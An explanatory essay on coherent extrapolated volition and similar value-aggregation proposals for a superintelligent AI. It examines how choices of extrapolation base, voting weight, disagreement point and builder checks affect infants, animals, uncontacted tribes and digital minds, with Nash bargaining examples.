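# How procedures that aggregate extrapolated human values treat agents with little power

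## What are these procedures, and where can power enter them?

Under some proposals, a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, combine the answers into one decision, and act on it. Its designers would specify this procedure instead of a list of values. The best known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

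Such a procedure has to start from somebody's wishes. Adults who own things, follow politics and can cause trouble will probably be included in any arrangement that needs their consent. Infants, animals, members of an uncontacted tribe and digital minds (computer programs that might have interests of their own) have little or no ability to vote, bargain, contribute or threaten. Their treatment would depend on details of the procedure that look technical and are easy to overlook.

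### Extrapolating a single mind

Suppose a friend asks you to fetch some orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think he would have asked for it had he known what you now know. This example comes from *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). The entry calls this extrapolating your friend's volition. You added a fact to your model of his mind and used the model to predict what he would choose.

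Arguments and self-knowledge can change a choice too. A man bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A campaigner against green shoes who believes she acts from goodness of heart might change her mind after seeing a printout of her emotions that includes a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes. Extrapolated volition is what a being would want if it knew more, had considered more arguments and understood itself better. Moral philosophy has related ideas. John Rawls and Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles and particular judgments against each other until they fit. John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed ideal advisor theories, on which, roughly, a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would recommend.

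Yudkowsky named three quantities for tracking how an extrapolation can go wrong, though he called all three ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability: nobody can tell which of several things you would end up wanting. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are today. Different ways of making a mind wiser may also lead to different wishes. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Simon Skade (2026) describes one response, which is to run several extrapolation procedures on the same person and act only where their results agree.

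### From one mind to many

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) covers everyone alive. Under CEV, an AI should act on what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the people we hope to be and had grown up farther together, but only where those wishes converge.

The lemonade is a case of knowing more. Thinking faster covers the conclusions a person would reach with another week's thought or a better brain. To illustrate being closer to the people we hope to be, Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who decides to murder Steve and gives a respectable reason. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would deepen over the years. The murder is Fred's decision, but Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's volition. Growing up farther together means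 that the AI should model people as they influence one another, rather than as each would develop alone.

The word "coherent" means that the AI may act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, not that they will agree. In a remark preserved in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky adds that where people's wishes could settle in more than one way, the AI should keep acceptable options open and let people choose. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example in which nearly everyone, on reflection, might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while disagreement about pizza toppings goes on forever. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

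Extrapolating people's values and combining them are separate operations, and either can fail while the other succeeds. An AI could model every person's considered wishes perfectly and then combine them in a way that ignores a tenth of humanity. Combining them requires an aggregation rule, such as a weighted sum, a vote, or a bargain, to turn many people's wishes into one decision.

Writers often use "CEV" for the extrapolation alone, without the aggregation. In April 2026 the LessWrong writer habryka argued, in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, that the great majority of people would want a world full of flourishing beings if they had time to reflect and no need to hold on to power. A reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, appeared the next month. This dispute is about extrapolating one person's values. If one extrapolated mind is in charge, there is nothing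 to aggregate, and everyone else, including political enemies, newborns and cows, gets what that mind cares to give them. In the same essay, habryka grants that broad representation still matters, partly because a future that goes to whoever races fastest gives everyone a reason to race.

### The rules of 2004 and their withdrawal

An AI that acts only where wishes cohere needs a standard for how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky described one in words but gave no formula. He defined coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the matter at hand, with no strong opposition. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, but muddled opposition reduces it less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity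 might therefore counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

The rules also made it easier to stop things than to start them, since ruling out a narrow range of futures takes far less consensus than steering humanity into one. Distance and spread weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably does justify keeping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

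These rules would have given real protection to a weak group included in the count. Bargaining power, meaning what a party can obtain, block, contribute or threaten without the others' consent, plays no part in them. A poor minority with deep and settled opposition to a particular plan could hope to block it even if nobody needed that minority for anything, but it could hope for much less if it needed something done. Giving less weight to muddled wishes would probably most disadvantage beings whose wishes are least organised, such as small children, who have strong emotions but no settled philosophy to lend them weight.

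Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky took the coherence rules out of the initial dynamic, the procedure that the programmers set going and that asks what humanity wants in its place. He had come to think that he was confusing this procedure with what he called a Nice Place to Live, an arrangement under which people might actually spend some time. He assigned the rules to the Nice Place to Live because a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people must compromise on how to remove it. He thought a sufficiently strong win might need the power to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The rules could return to the initial dynamic only if they did not clog it, demand unrealistic unanimity or obstruct the next rewriting.

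Losing the easy "no" matters most to the weak, because that "no" let a small group stop a large one. Without it, the starting procedure does not guarantee small groups that power. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent unit and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%, which he called "a real possibility". He also imagined a selfish majority passing a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The selfish voters would lose nothing under this rule, and its victims do not yet exist to vote against it.

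When a questioner pressed him on this, he still declined to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic. He held that doing so would mean taking over the world on behalf of the programmers' opinions, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would have a bill of rights, but this is a hope about what extrapolated people are like, and nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

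### An ideal for a later AI

Nobody has built a system that computes CEV, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed it, does not recommend it as a first target. On Arbital, he presents it as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence for people who are extremely confident that they can align one on a complicated goal. He says a project's first AI should carry out some limited task, and CEV might suit its second. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he writes that CEV is "far out of reach" for a first try because what the AI would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach it in one attempt.

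Sources from 2025 and 2026 still describe CEV as underspecified. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* (2025) objects that CEV relies on strong assumptions about the convergence of values and is "notably ambiguous as to implementation". Skade writes that nobody has specified it precisely, that there are still open questions about how to reconcile conflicting preferences, and that people often use the name as a placeholder for whatever the right target turns out to be. In the comments on his post, he also agrees that nobody should aim for CEV at present.

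One participant in that discussion claimed that Yudkowsky had disavowed CEV almost immediately, but retracted the word after others objected. The mistake is understandable, because the 2004 paper contains both the reversal on the coherence rules and a remark that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He did not scrap it, and LessWrong's copy of his later account, last edited in August 2023, still defends CEV as an ideal. Claims about what CEV would do for the weak are therefore claims about an unfinished design that exists only on paper. One can work out what a given rule permits, but no one can run the procedure to check.

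### Four places where power can enter

Power can enter these procedures through who is included in the base (the agents whose values are extrapolated), how much weight each vote gets, what happens if the agents fail to agree (the disagreement point), and who builds and checks the system. Treating agents equally in one of these respects does not guarantee equal treatment in the others.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky's base is all living humans, mainly because he thinks this is the simplest group that gives nobody in the current political process cause for resentment. It includes people with no power. Arbital lists very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients, if they can be revived. The base excludes chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky would let humanity's majority volition decide whether to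 extend citizenship to them in the next round. Beings outside the base therefore depend on those inside for admission, and the case of the 80% shows that members can also expel one another.

Voting weight is how much one member of the base counts in the aggregation rule. Yudkowsky held that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He strongly disliked the suggestion of weighting people by wisdom and kindness, which he thought smacked of disenfranchisement, though he accepted that an extrapolated majority might choose it. A reader commenting on Arbital imagines a rich woman who proposes weighting people by their current influence in the world. The reader argues that if the purpose of CEV is to keep people from fighting over AI, each person needs enough influence to have no incentive to defect. Equal votes would cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.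 By that reasoning, people with little power would get little weight, because their defection would harm no one.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Bargaining rules count a party's gain as whatever it receives above that point. Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide under a rule that splits the gains from a deal equally. If both would have nothing without a deal, each ends with 50. If one could secure 60 alone and the other 10, the deal adds 30 units, each receives 15 of them, and they finish with 75 and 25. The rule treats the parties alike in both cases, so the inequality in the second comes entirely from what each could secure alone.

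The 2004 paper describes no bargaining, so it needs no disagreement point. Yudkowsky's later account does need one because it borrows a parliamentary model in which delegates negotiate on behalf of different views. In a 2023 note on Arbital, he conceded Thomas Cederborg's objection to one choice of disagreement point, the random-dictator baseline, in which a lottery picks one member to decide everything. That baseline can give enormous leverage to a tiny group that sincerely wants to harm everyone else.

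Power can also enter through the people who build the system and those who check it before it runs. The builders choose the definition of extrapolation from which the AI starts, and Yudkowsky admitted that different satisfactory definitions might lead to different final results. He would forbid programmers to tinker with a running CEV but would let them refuse to run it. They might appoint a Last Judge, one person who looks at the predicted outcome and approves or rejects it. After a rejection, they could try another version. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he put at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

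The check described on Arbital is more elaborate. The AI extrapolates the values of everyone on Earth and combines the results. It then separately extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and this extrapolated group can approve or reject the outcome but not amend it. If the group rejects it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of their decision-making that would act without caring about others' welfare if given unchecked power. If the group rejects the new result too, the AI shuts down safely or the project uses a fallback agreed in advance.

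This check is partly motivated by concern for the weak. In Yudkowsky's scenario, 90% of humanity is content to create artificial people and hurt them. But the check also gives contributors an explicit extra say, and contribution is a form of bargaining power. The artificial people have no part in the check and are safe if enough contributors object on their behalf.

### Direct and indirect representation

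A being is represented directly if its own volition or interests enter the aggregation rule, and indirectly if it counts only so far as members of the base care about it. In CEV, a member of an uncontacted tribe is represented directly and a cow is not. Arbital still considers the cow's prospects good. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group strongly opposed to it should be able to prevent it. But the group would have to use influence it could have used for something else, and the cow would be protected only to the extent that the group cares about it.

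Having one's own vote is not always better. Yudkowsky considers how a design that gave every individual their own extrapolated wish would affect a six-month-old. He argues that the idea of becoming an adult human comes from the infant's genes and parents and is not in the infant's mind. If that mind were extrapolated alone, it might grow into something vast and strange that never wanted to be a person in our sense. He raises the same difficulty about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, whose extrapolated wishes might not include what the rest of us would call rescue.

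He therefore preferred a collective procedure, in which other people's wishes affect what happens to the infant, though he allowed that a later civilization might call him a bastard for it. He also argued that a collective procedure is more cautious, because it can vote to become an individual one, but the change can't be made in the other direction. The argument is good as long as the collective treats the infant well in the meantime, but the infant can't make it do so.

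Marginal agents are beings whose moral standing or ability to take part in an agreement is absent, partial or disputed, such as infants, people with severe dementia, animals and digital minds. Under CEV, some are better placed than others. A human infant has a vote, though its content is uncertain, and billions of adults care what happens to the infant. A cow doesn't have a vote and depends entirely on adults caring what happens to it.

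## Who gets a vote, and would the votes be equal?

Infants have a vote and cows have none because Yudkowsky limited the extrapolation base to living humans. The choice of base affects what the AI will do, because he does not expect all minds to reach the same conclusions, even with enough knowledge and time to think. On Arbital he calls it unlikely that even all humans carry the same moral questions inside them, and he thinks the extrapolated wishes of other animals might be very strange.

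He defends his choice by considering groups that a critic might want to add (mammals, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, the dead) and then asking why living people with no power should count. Some of his reasons appeal to what a group could do to the project if it felt cheated, while others appeal to the chance of correcting a mistake later or to plain decency. These reasons do not all support including the same groups.

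### Animals, distant minds and the dead

Yudkowsky says that we might be wrong to think mammals matter morally, and that giving each of them a vote would build that mistake into the AI's starting point. The extrapolation can correct the opposite mistake of leaving them out, because if nearly all of us would decide after long thought that we should care about mammals, and even consult their wishes about the planet's future, our extrapolated volitions will decide the same and act for us.

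He also argues that a person can want pigs to live well without wanting their extrapolated wishes to help steer the Earth. In his example, the other animals outvote the humans and choose a world in which the animals alive today become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka similarly guesses that most animals, given the same chance to grow wiser, would end up with values far from ours.

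Yudkowsky points out that both arguments would also let the AI's builders leave out everyone else. The builders could be wrong that extrapolating strangers is a good idea, and if they are right, their own extrapolated volitions will lead the AI to do it. They could also care about strangers without giving them a say, since what strangers would want on reflection might include "some spectacular horror". To include strangers but exclude pigs, he needs a reason that applies to only one of them.

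Yudkowsky treats the protection of animals as a political question within the project. Some people would like the programmers to write it into the rules from the start, so that nobody has to use any influence to secure it. Others don't care about animals and might think this unfair. Yudkowsky says the programmers have no particular reason to side with either group. He thinks the people who want the protection should use some of their own influence to get it, through something like the parliamentary model. Parents wouldn't have to do this for a baby, because the baby would have its own vote.

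Yudkowsky then asks whether the contributors' check, which lets those who built the system reject a terrible result, would make it safe to try a base that includes animals. He answers, without claiming that the check would fail, that mammals aren't sponsoring the project or allowing it to go ahead, and they won't get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world without any concern for fairness. He therefore places them outside the Schelling point, the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out to all of them. For example, two friends who lose each other in a crowd might both go back to the entrance.

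An AI might also conclude that intelligent beings exist elsewhere, perhaps in enormous numbers across a multiverse. Yudkowsky leaves them out on similar grounds. Many of them might have wishes as alien to us as those of an ichneumonid wasp, whose larvae eat other insects alive. Human volitions could still lead to the inclusion of these beings if that turned out to be a good idea, but the beings aren't here to protest being left out.

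The dead are a harder case for him. Some of them did contribute, such as I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote about an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and their wishes would probably be much less alien than an animal's. So he again uses a political argument, that the dead take no part in the current political process. A supermajority of extrapolated volitions can still choose to consult Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, if it finds that fair. He adds that Szilard won't be able to object if the programmers don't arrange this in advance.

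### Powerless people

Very young children, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients (people frozen after legal death in the hope of revival) cannot support or oppose the project either. Yudkowsky includes them anyway, because he thinks ignoring powerless living people would be more of a "jerk" thing to do than ignoring powerless dead ones. His other reasons are that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them, and that including them keeps the boundary simple.

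The point about relatives is an indirect appeal to power, and it fits the cases badly. Almost everyone related to a member of an uncontacted tribe is in the tribe, and an orphan may have nobody to take offence. But Szilard had relatives, as did most people who died last year, and many people would take offence on behalf of their dogs. If offended third parties could earn someone a vote, the recently dead and well-loved pets would have better claims than the tribe.

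Being present in the future is a better reason to count someone, but it covers more beings than Yudkowsky wants. It seems to be what separates the cryonics patient, who is legally dead, from Szilard. A child born the day after the AI settles its base will also be present, probably for longer than most people who have a vote, but won't get one. Next year's farm animals and any digital minds that people create later will also be present without a vote.

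Much of CEV's appeal comes from its decency. Yudkowsky says that extrapolating only your friends would make you a jerk to everyone else, and that doing what everybody would agree on is about the least jerkish use of a superintelligence. But in defending votes for the powerless, he compares powerless living people with the dead and not with powerless living animals, a comparison that is awkward for him because a pig is also alive, wants things, and can be hurt by what others decide. One can reply that decency to a pig requires treating it well, not asking how it would vote, but the same is true of a two-year-old. No country lets two-year-olds vote, and hardly anyone thinks this unkind, because parents and courts are supposed to look after them. If a child needs a vote in CEV because good treatment by others is not guaranteed, it is hard to see why a pig doesn't need one too.

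One obvious difference is that a child, unlike a pig or a wasp, will grow into someone with opinions about how we treated it. Yudkowsky can't rely heavily on this, because he worries that a six-month-old's mind, extrapolated by itself, might never develop towards human adulthood. The fear of alien wishes counts against including pigs and wasps, so it should count a little against including babies too, but he includes them.

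### Applying power and error-correction to everyone

If power alone decided who gets a vote, most living people would be excluded along with the children. A subsistence farmer who has never used a computer has about as much ability to stop an AI company as a toddler does. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI will extrapolate the volitions of seven people with equal weight. Fred funds the project, Grace works on it, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. The other four, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dennis, neither help nor hinder it. A base chosen by power would include only the first three.

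Relying on error-correction would shrink the base further, because it always gives a reason to leave somebody out and trust whoever remains. A commenter on *Moral Alignment*, a 2025 LessWrong post, followed this reasoning until only one person was left. The post, which takes its idea from Ronen Bar, proposes making AI a positive force for all sentient beings instead of aligning it with human values. The commenter asked whether the writer was judging this by his own values. If so, an AI aligned to him alone would be at least as good, since it would care about all sentient beings if he did. By this logic, a builder who believes that everyone should count can extrapolate only his own values.

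Another commenter compared including only humans in the base, and hoping they will care about animals, to including only Americans and hoping they will care about foreigners. The commenter did expect extrapolated humans to grant animals some moral status. Extrapolated Americans might also be very generous to foreigners, but most foreigners would not want to depend on that.

The error-correction argument also leaves unclear who "we" are. Yudkowsky says that if our extrapolated volitions don't decide to include mammals, then including them wasn't right. But in the theory of ethics he sets out on the same Arbital page, the meaning of "right" depends on the extrapolated volition of the person saying it. If yours would give pigs a vote and most other people's would not, the majority is mistaken by your standard, and the procedure has no way to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky accepts this in the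 case of artificial people. He says that if 90% of humanity were content to hurt them, the project's sponsors would have no reason to treat the majority's verdict as wiser than their own.

His worry that a vote for mammals would be permanent has some merit, since new members can use their votes to resist removal. How serious this is depends on how many votes they have. If all the animals together held 1% of the influence, the humans could presumably take it back. But a pig wrongly left out has no way to press for its own admission.

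### A line that is easy to agree on

Yudkowsky's choices fit together better if the boundary is mainly meant as a truce among the people who could fight over an AI, who need a rule they can all accept quickly. Admitting only competent or well-informed adults would require a test, and someone would have to decide about teenagers, people with dementia, and people who have never heard of AI. Everyone near the cut-off would have a reason to dispute it. Including "every living human" avoids these disputes. On this reading, powerless people are included because excluding them would cause more trouble than it is worth.

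Giving small, powerless groups of people equal votes would take little influence from everyone else. In a world of eight billion people, a tribe of 200 would hold one forty-millionth of the vote. Counting hundreds of millions of young children would dilute other people's votes more and shift influence towards countries with high birth rates, although the children are unlikely to vote as a bloc. Equal votes for all mammals would make humans a small minority. The powerless beings Yudkowsky includes are those whom the powerful can include without losing control, though he doesn't put it so bluntly.

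This means that whether weak humans get a vote depends on where it is convenient to draw the line. A treaty among states could draw an equally simple line around the adult citizens of its signatories, which would leave out children and stateless people. And the line around humans may not stay simple. The category looks natural at present partly because no other living species is very close to human. A commenter on *Moral Alignment* asks what happens if humanity splits into several subspecies, if people raise apes to human intelligence, or if those in charge decide that certain humans "don't count".

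Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect agreement, using the example of two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither wants to average the two. They could still agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple theories, and let it find the answer. People who disagree about values might likewise agree on CEV, most easily before anybody knows what it would decide. If Alice asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to have the AI follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's, she has to persuade them that hers is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs. Yudkowsky asks why they wouldn't then extrapolate everyone.

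The argument depends on people not knowing the outcome. They can't predict what CEV would decide about meat a thousand years from now, but they will know in advance whether they are in the base and how much their vote will count. A billionaire knows that equal votes will reduce his influence, and humans know that excluding pigs would not exclude them. The argument also applies only to those whose agreement Alice needs, and she does not need the agreement of babies.

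### Coordination or moral status?

Habryka took the political reasoning further in the discussion under *Moral Alignment*, which began with an objection from Julian Bradshaw. Bradshaw thought CEV had one serious problem, which was that it takes only humans as a source of values. Animals, aliens and AIs are represented indirectly at best, and this did not seem quite just to him. He asked readers to imagine a society of thinking, feeling beings of whom only a quarter are human. It would clearly be wrong, he said, for the AI running that society not to treat the other three quarters as a primary concern. He argued that extrapolated humans would forbid this wrong only if a significant part of idealised humanity saw it as one.

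He noted that few humans want a mollusc's values to count as much as their own, and he did not ask for one vote per animal. He raised the possibility of weighting beings by sentience or letting humanity promote its intellectual peers by consensus. He himself preferred to include beings roughly like humans, the sort that would fit into *Star Trek*'s Federation.

Habryka replied that people who make this objection are confusing morality with game theory. He argued that humans are in the base because they form a natural coalition, and that coalition will decide which values an AI ends up with. He called this a matter of power and the need to coordinate, not of who cares about whom. Each person would ideally like the AI to follow only their own values, but they accept a wider base because building the AI requires the cooperation of other people. It does not require the cooperation of animals.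 Anyone who cares about animals will have that concern in their own extrapolated volition, and the animals will get their share of the future if the people in control want them to.

In a footnote, he allowed one possible addition to the base: powerful AI systems that humans are cooperating with. On his view, an AI that could wreck the project might be included, while a digital mind that can suffer but has no leverage would be left out, as pigs are.

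Another commenter doubted that people who discuss CEV normally think of humanity as the set of parties one has to bargain with. He had thought Yudkowsky referred to humanity because humanity's values are what Yudkowsky cares about. Habryka answered by quoting Arbital's passage about mammals, which mentions avoiding a "slap-fight" over who rules the world. The passage supports habryka's view about mammals, but it doesn't settle the matter for powerless people. Yudkowsky's first reason for including them is that ignoring them would be unkind, and the need for cooperation can't explain why a baby or an uncontacted tribe has a vote.

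Bradshaw accepted the game-theoretic argument but said the moral question was still worth asking. Habryka agreed, but wanted to leave it to a superintelligence running CEV. He said the question could wait until we were much smarter, and that there was plenty of time. Bradshaw thought it might be too late by then. Other beings could become sources of value in their own right only if humanity's extrapolated volition allowed it, which is possible but not guaranteed. Habryka said he saw no reason to make an irreversible decision now.

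Humans lose little by leaving the status of animals for a wiser humanity to decide, and they avoid a mistake that would be hard to undo. Animals bear whatever happens to them in the meantime, and they lose if the eventual answer is wrong. Habryka's distinction is still useful because it means people can be leaving someone out of the base without judging their worth. The distinction explains why powerful people include one another but gives them no reason to include anyone else, so what animals and weak AIs receive depends on how much the people in the base happen to care about them.

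His 2026 essay on Putin has the same limit. In it, he wants broad representation partly to avoid rewarding whoever races fastest, and partly because another person's extrapolated values would suit him less well than his own. He also suggests that it might be right to commit to destroying everything rather than hand it to whoever did most to endanger the world. That threat is meant to deter people who are able to race, and uncontacted tribes are not among them.

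### One vote each, or weight by influence?

If people are included in the base because others need their cooperation, someone whose cooperation matters more could reasonably ask for more than one vote. The commenter who had questioned habryka's reading of Yudkowsky argued that if CEV is a bargain, it will probably drastically overrepresent powerful people, such as employees of AI companies and heads of state. He found this unattractive and said it isn't what people usually mean by CEV.

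Habryka admitted that there was a hard bargaining problem, but argued that "all of humanity equally" was the option that stood out most, at least in current society, and that it resembled a principle on which countries such as the United States are organised. His opponent knew of no bargain that had ended with everyone in the world counting equally, and added that most democracies don't work that way internally. He expected that, if AI did not take over, a few powerful people, some of them speaking for whole nations, would negotiate an ad hoc division. He thought equal weight too implausible to be worth much discussion as a practical solution.

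The United Nations is some evidence for his side. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly recommendations. In the Security Council, which can order sanctions and authorise force, the five permanent members each have a veto. States accepted equal votes where doing so took little power from the strongest of them. Even in the Assembly, votes are equal between states rather than people, so Tuvalu has the same vote as India.

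Habryka's best reply was that it is just as implausible that the powerful would agree on very unequal shares without a lot of people panicking, racing to build their own AI and losing the future. A simple division is easier to defend than a complicated one, which gives everybody something to haggle over. It is also easier to check, which matters because outsiders would want to inspect the instructions given to the AI. He expected that AI systems might help with some of the bargaining and would also favour simple terms. He thought any reasonable allocation was so much better than a fight over world domination that he would not quibble over the details, and he would switch to another rule if it stood out more.

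That last concession shows that little of his case is about equality. Habryka backs one vote each because he thinks people can agree on it. If "one vote for each adult" or "one share for each government" proved easier to agree on, the same argument would support that instead. Other commenters doubted parts of his case. One observed that countries don't hold referendums on whether to fire nuclear weapons. Habryka said that a nuclear launch is a matter of minutes, whereas choosing an AI's values needn't be. Someone replied that countries don't hold referendums on their nuclear strike policies either, though those needn't be settled in minutes. Someone else asked whether anybody had rigorously shown that racing would sacrifice the future at all.

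The Arbital reader who imagined a rich woman asking for more votes had already complained that equal votes take influence from the people most able to defect. Suppose an investor's decisions now account for a thousandth of what happens with AI. One vote in eight billion would cut her share by a factor of eight million, so she might well prefer to take her chances in a race.

One answer is that a superintelligence would make everyone so rich that the size of each person's share would hardly matter. The reader accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. An eight-billionth of a vastly larger economy might be far more than the investor could spend on herself and her family. But many people also have wishes about the rest of the world, and these compete for resources. An investor who wants no animal anywhere to suffer won't be satisfied with a comfortable house, so she would still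 give up something she cares about by accepting an equal vote. This competition also affects those who have no vote, because their friends' concern for them is a wish about the world rather than about the friends' own lives.

The same reader doubts that one vote for each living person stands out as much as Yudkowsky thinks. Besides the rich woman's proposal, he says somebody could argue for counting equally every creature that an AI can plausibly extrapolate, or every human who has ever lived. Somebody could also argue for giving some weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. He calls these a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives and thinks none is strong enough to rule out the others. He then imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and not wanting to be a jerk about it. He could divide all resources equally among living humans or leave everything as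 it is. He thinks people would justifiably object to either, and he sees no simple story about which is right.

Someone replied to his comment by pointing him to newly added sections on selfish majorities and on "Why include everyone", but doubted that they would satisfy him. The arguments about the base answer part of his complaint, because they give reasons for excluding the dead and animals. They don't explain why influence should have no effect on the weight of a vote when the ability to protest helps decide who gets one.

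One participant in the *Moral Alignment* discussion defended equality without assuming that the powerful would like it. Powerful actors will try to tilt the result towards themselves, he argued, and everyone who doesn't want that needs a principle to rally around. "We should all be equal" is the obvious one. He feared that if each group insisted on an addition before joining, the coalition would fall apart and the powerful would "stomp on the weak". Vegans would want votes for animals, longtermists for future people, and ancestor worshippers for their great-great-grandfathers, while Mormons would want God's preferences to count infinitely.

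If he is right, poor and powerless humans have an interest in keeping animals out of the base, since every extra claimant makes the equal-votes coalition harder to hold together. But an even smaller coalition might be easier still to hold together, so the least powerful humans have no guarantee that the others will exclude only animals.

The coalition would also need leverage of its own. Habryka had pointed out that "one person, one vote" is already surprisingly close to how people govern themselves, so extending it to an AI would be a relatively small step. A commenter replied that governments gave people votes and freedoms largely out of self-interest, because human labour and thought are too valuable to waste and countries that let people flourish gain a compounding advantage. He added that nothing requires this to continue. As an example, he cited American politicians who argued that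 trade would make China richer and that its people would then demand democracy. China grew richer, but technology also gave its government new means of surveillance and control, and democracy did not follow.

An AI that could do most people's work would further weaken the reason to give those people a say. Yudkowsky's plan was for people to agree now on what the eventual builders should do, and to set up commitments or checks to hold them to it. That agreement is most valuable to people who can withhold only their labour and votes if they make it while someone still needs one or the other.

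## How do bargaining rules turn power into shares?

People who think of CEV as a bargain disagree about how much the powerful would get, and they rarely name the bargaining rule that would decide it. Economists have developed several such rules, and the choice among them matters a great deal to agents with little power.

Suppose a large state A, a small company B and an uncontacted tribe C have one unit of resources to divide. If they can't agree, A can secure 0.6 alone, B can secure 0.1, C gets nothing, and the other 0.3 is wasted, perhaps in a fight. Each party's utility, a number that measures how much it wants an outcome, equals its share. Because utility is linear in the share, an extra 0.01 is worth as much to a party with plenty as to a party with nothing.

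### Nash: an equal cut of the gains

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what two highly rational people should each expect from a chance to cooperate. He set down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. The two will not settle on one deal if another would be better for both. If their situations are exactly alike, they come out equal, which Nash explained as equality of bargaining skill. And if they would pick a certain deal from a long list, they will still pick it after some of the other deals come off the list. He proved that, since each person's units of utility are arbitrary, only one rule meets these conditions. The parties should choose the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

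(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here u₁ is what party 1 gets from the deal and d₁ is its disagreement point, so each bracket is one party's gain. Nash proved the result for two people, but the same product works for any number of parties. Because the rule multiplies gains, a deal that gives one party no gain scores zero, however well the others do.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. These numbers don't show that Bill did better than Jack, because the two scales can't be compared. If Jack measured his utility in units half the size, his numbers and every product would double, and the same swap would still have the highest product.

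For A, B and C, the gains from any deal that wastes nothing add up to 0.3. Three numbers with a fixed total have their largest product when they are equal, so each party gains 0.1. They finish with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

C gets a tenth of the unit even though it can secure nothing alone and the others don't need it for anything. The formula compares only a deal that everybody signs with no deal at all, so C can veto any deal and send A and B back to 0.6 and 0.1. C gets its tenth only because it is a member. If A and B negotiated without it, they would divide the 0.3 between themselves and finish with 0.75 and 0.25, each 0.05 better off. A fourth party as weak as C would also get an equal share of the gains and would reduce everyone's share of them to 0.075, so the number of members matters a lot if they might include animals or digital minds.

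If disagreement led to a lottery for sole control (the random-dictator baseline), each party would start with an expected third and the final shares would be equal. C does worse if its life without a deal is worse than nothing, as it might be for a digital mind whose owner keeps it in misery. If C's disagreement point is −0.2, the three disagreement points add up to 0.5, a deal adds another 0.5, and each party gains about 0.17. A then finishes with about 0.77, B with 0.27 and C with −0.03.

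C can finish below zero only if the others can transfer burdens to it, such as unpleasant work they would otherwise have to do. If they can't, C ends at zero, and A and B divide the whole unit 0.75 to 0.25. In both cases C has a full vote and a veto and is better off than it would be without a deal, but its life is at best no better than nothing.

A's share rose from 0.7 to 0.77 because C's prospects without a deal fell from 0 to −0.2. If A can lower C's prospects itself, it has a reason to do so before the bargaining starts. Nash ruled this out in 1950 by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended the theory to situations in which people can make threats.

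Using the present state of the world as the disagreement point doesn't remove the problem, because the present state already contains the results of past threats. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one commenter suggested that an AI should leave nobody worse off, in expectation, than they would be without it. Another objected that a kidnapper might get much of his satisfaction from keeping a slave. Freeing the slave would then make the kidnapper worse off, while doing nothing would make nobody worse off. The first commenter replied that the reason for the guarantee was political, since people who expect to lose will try to shut the project down, and that it could be limited to people with the power to do so. That limit might remove the kidnapper's guarantee, but it would also remove the slave's.

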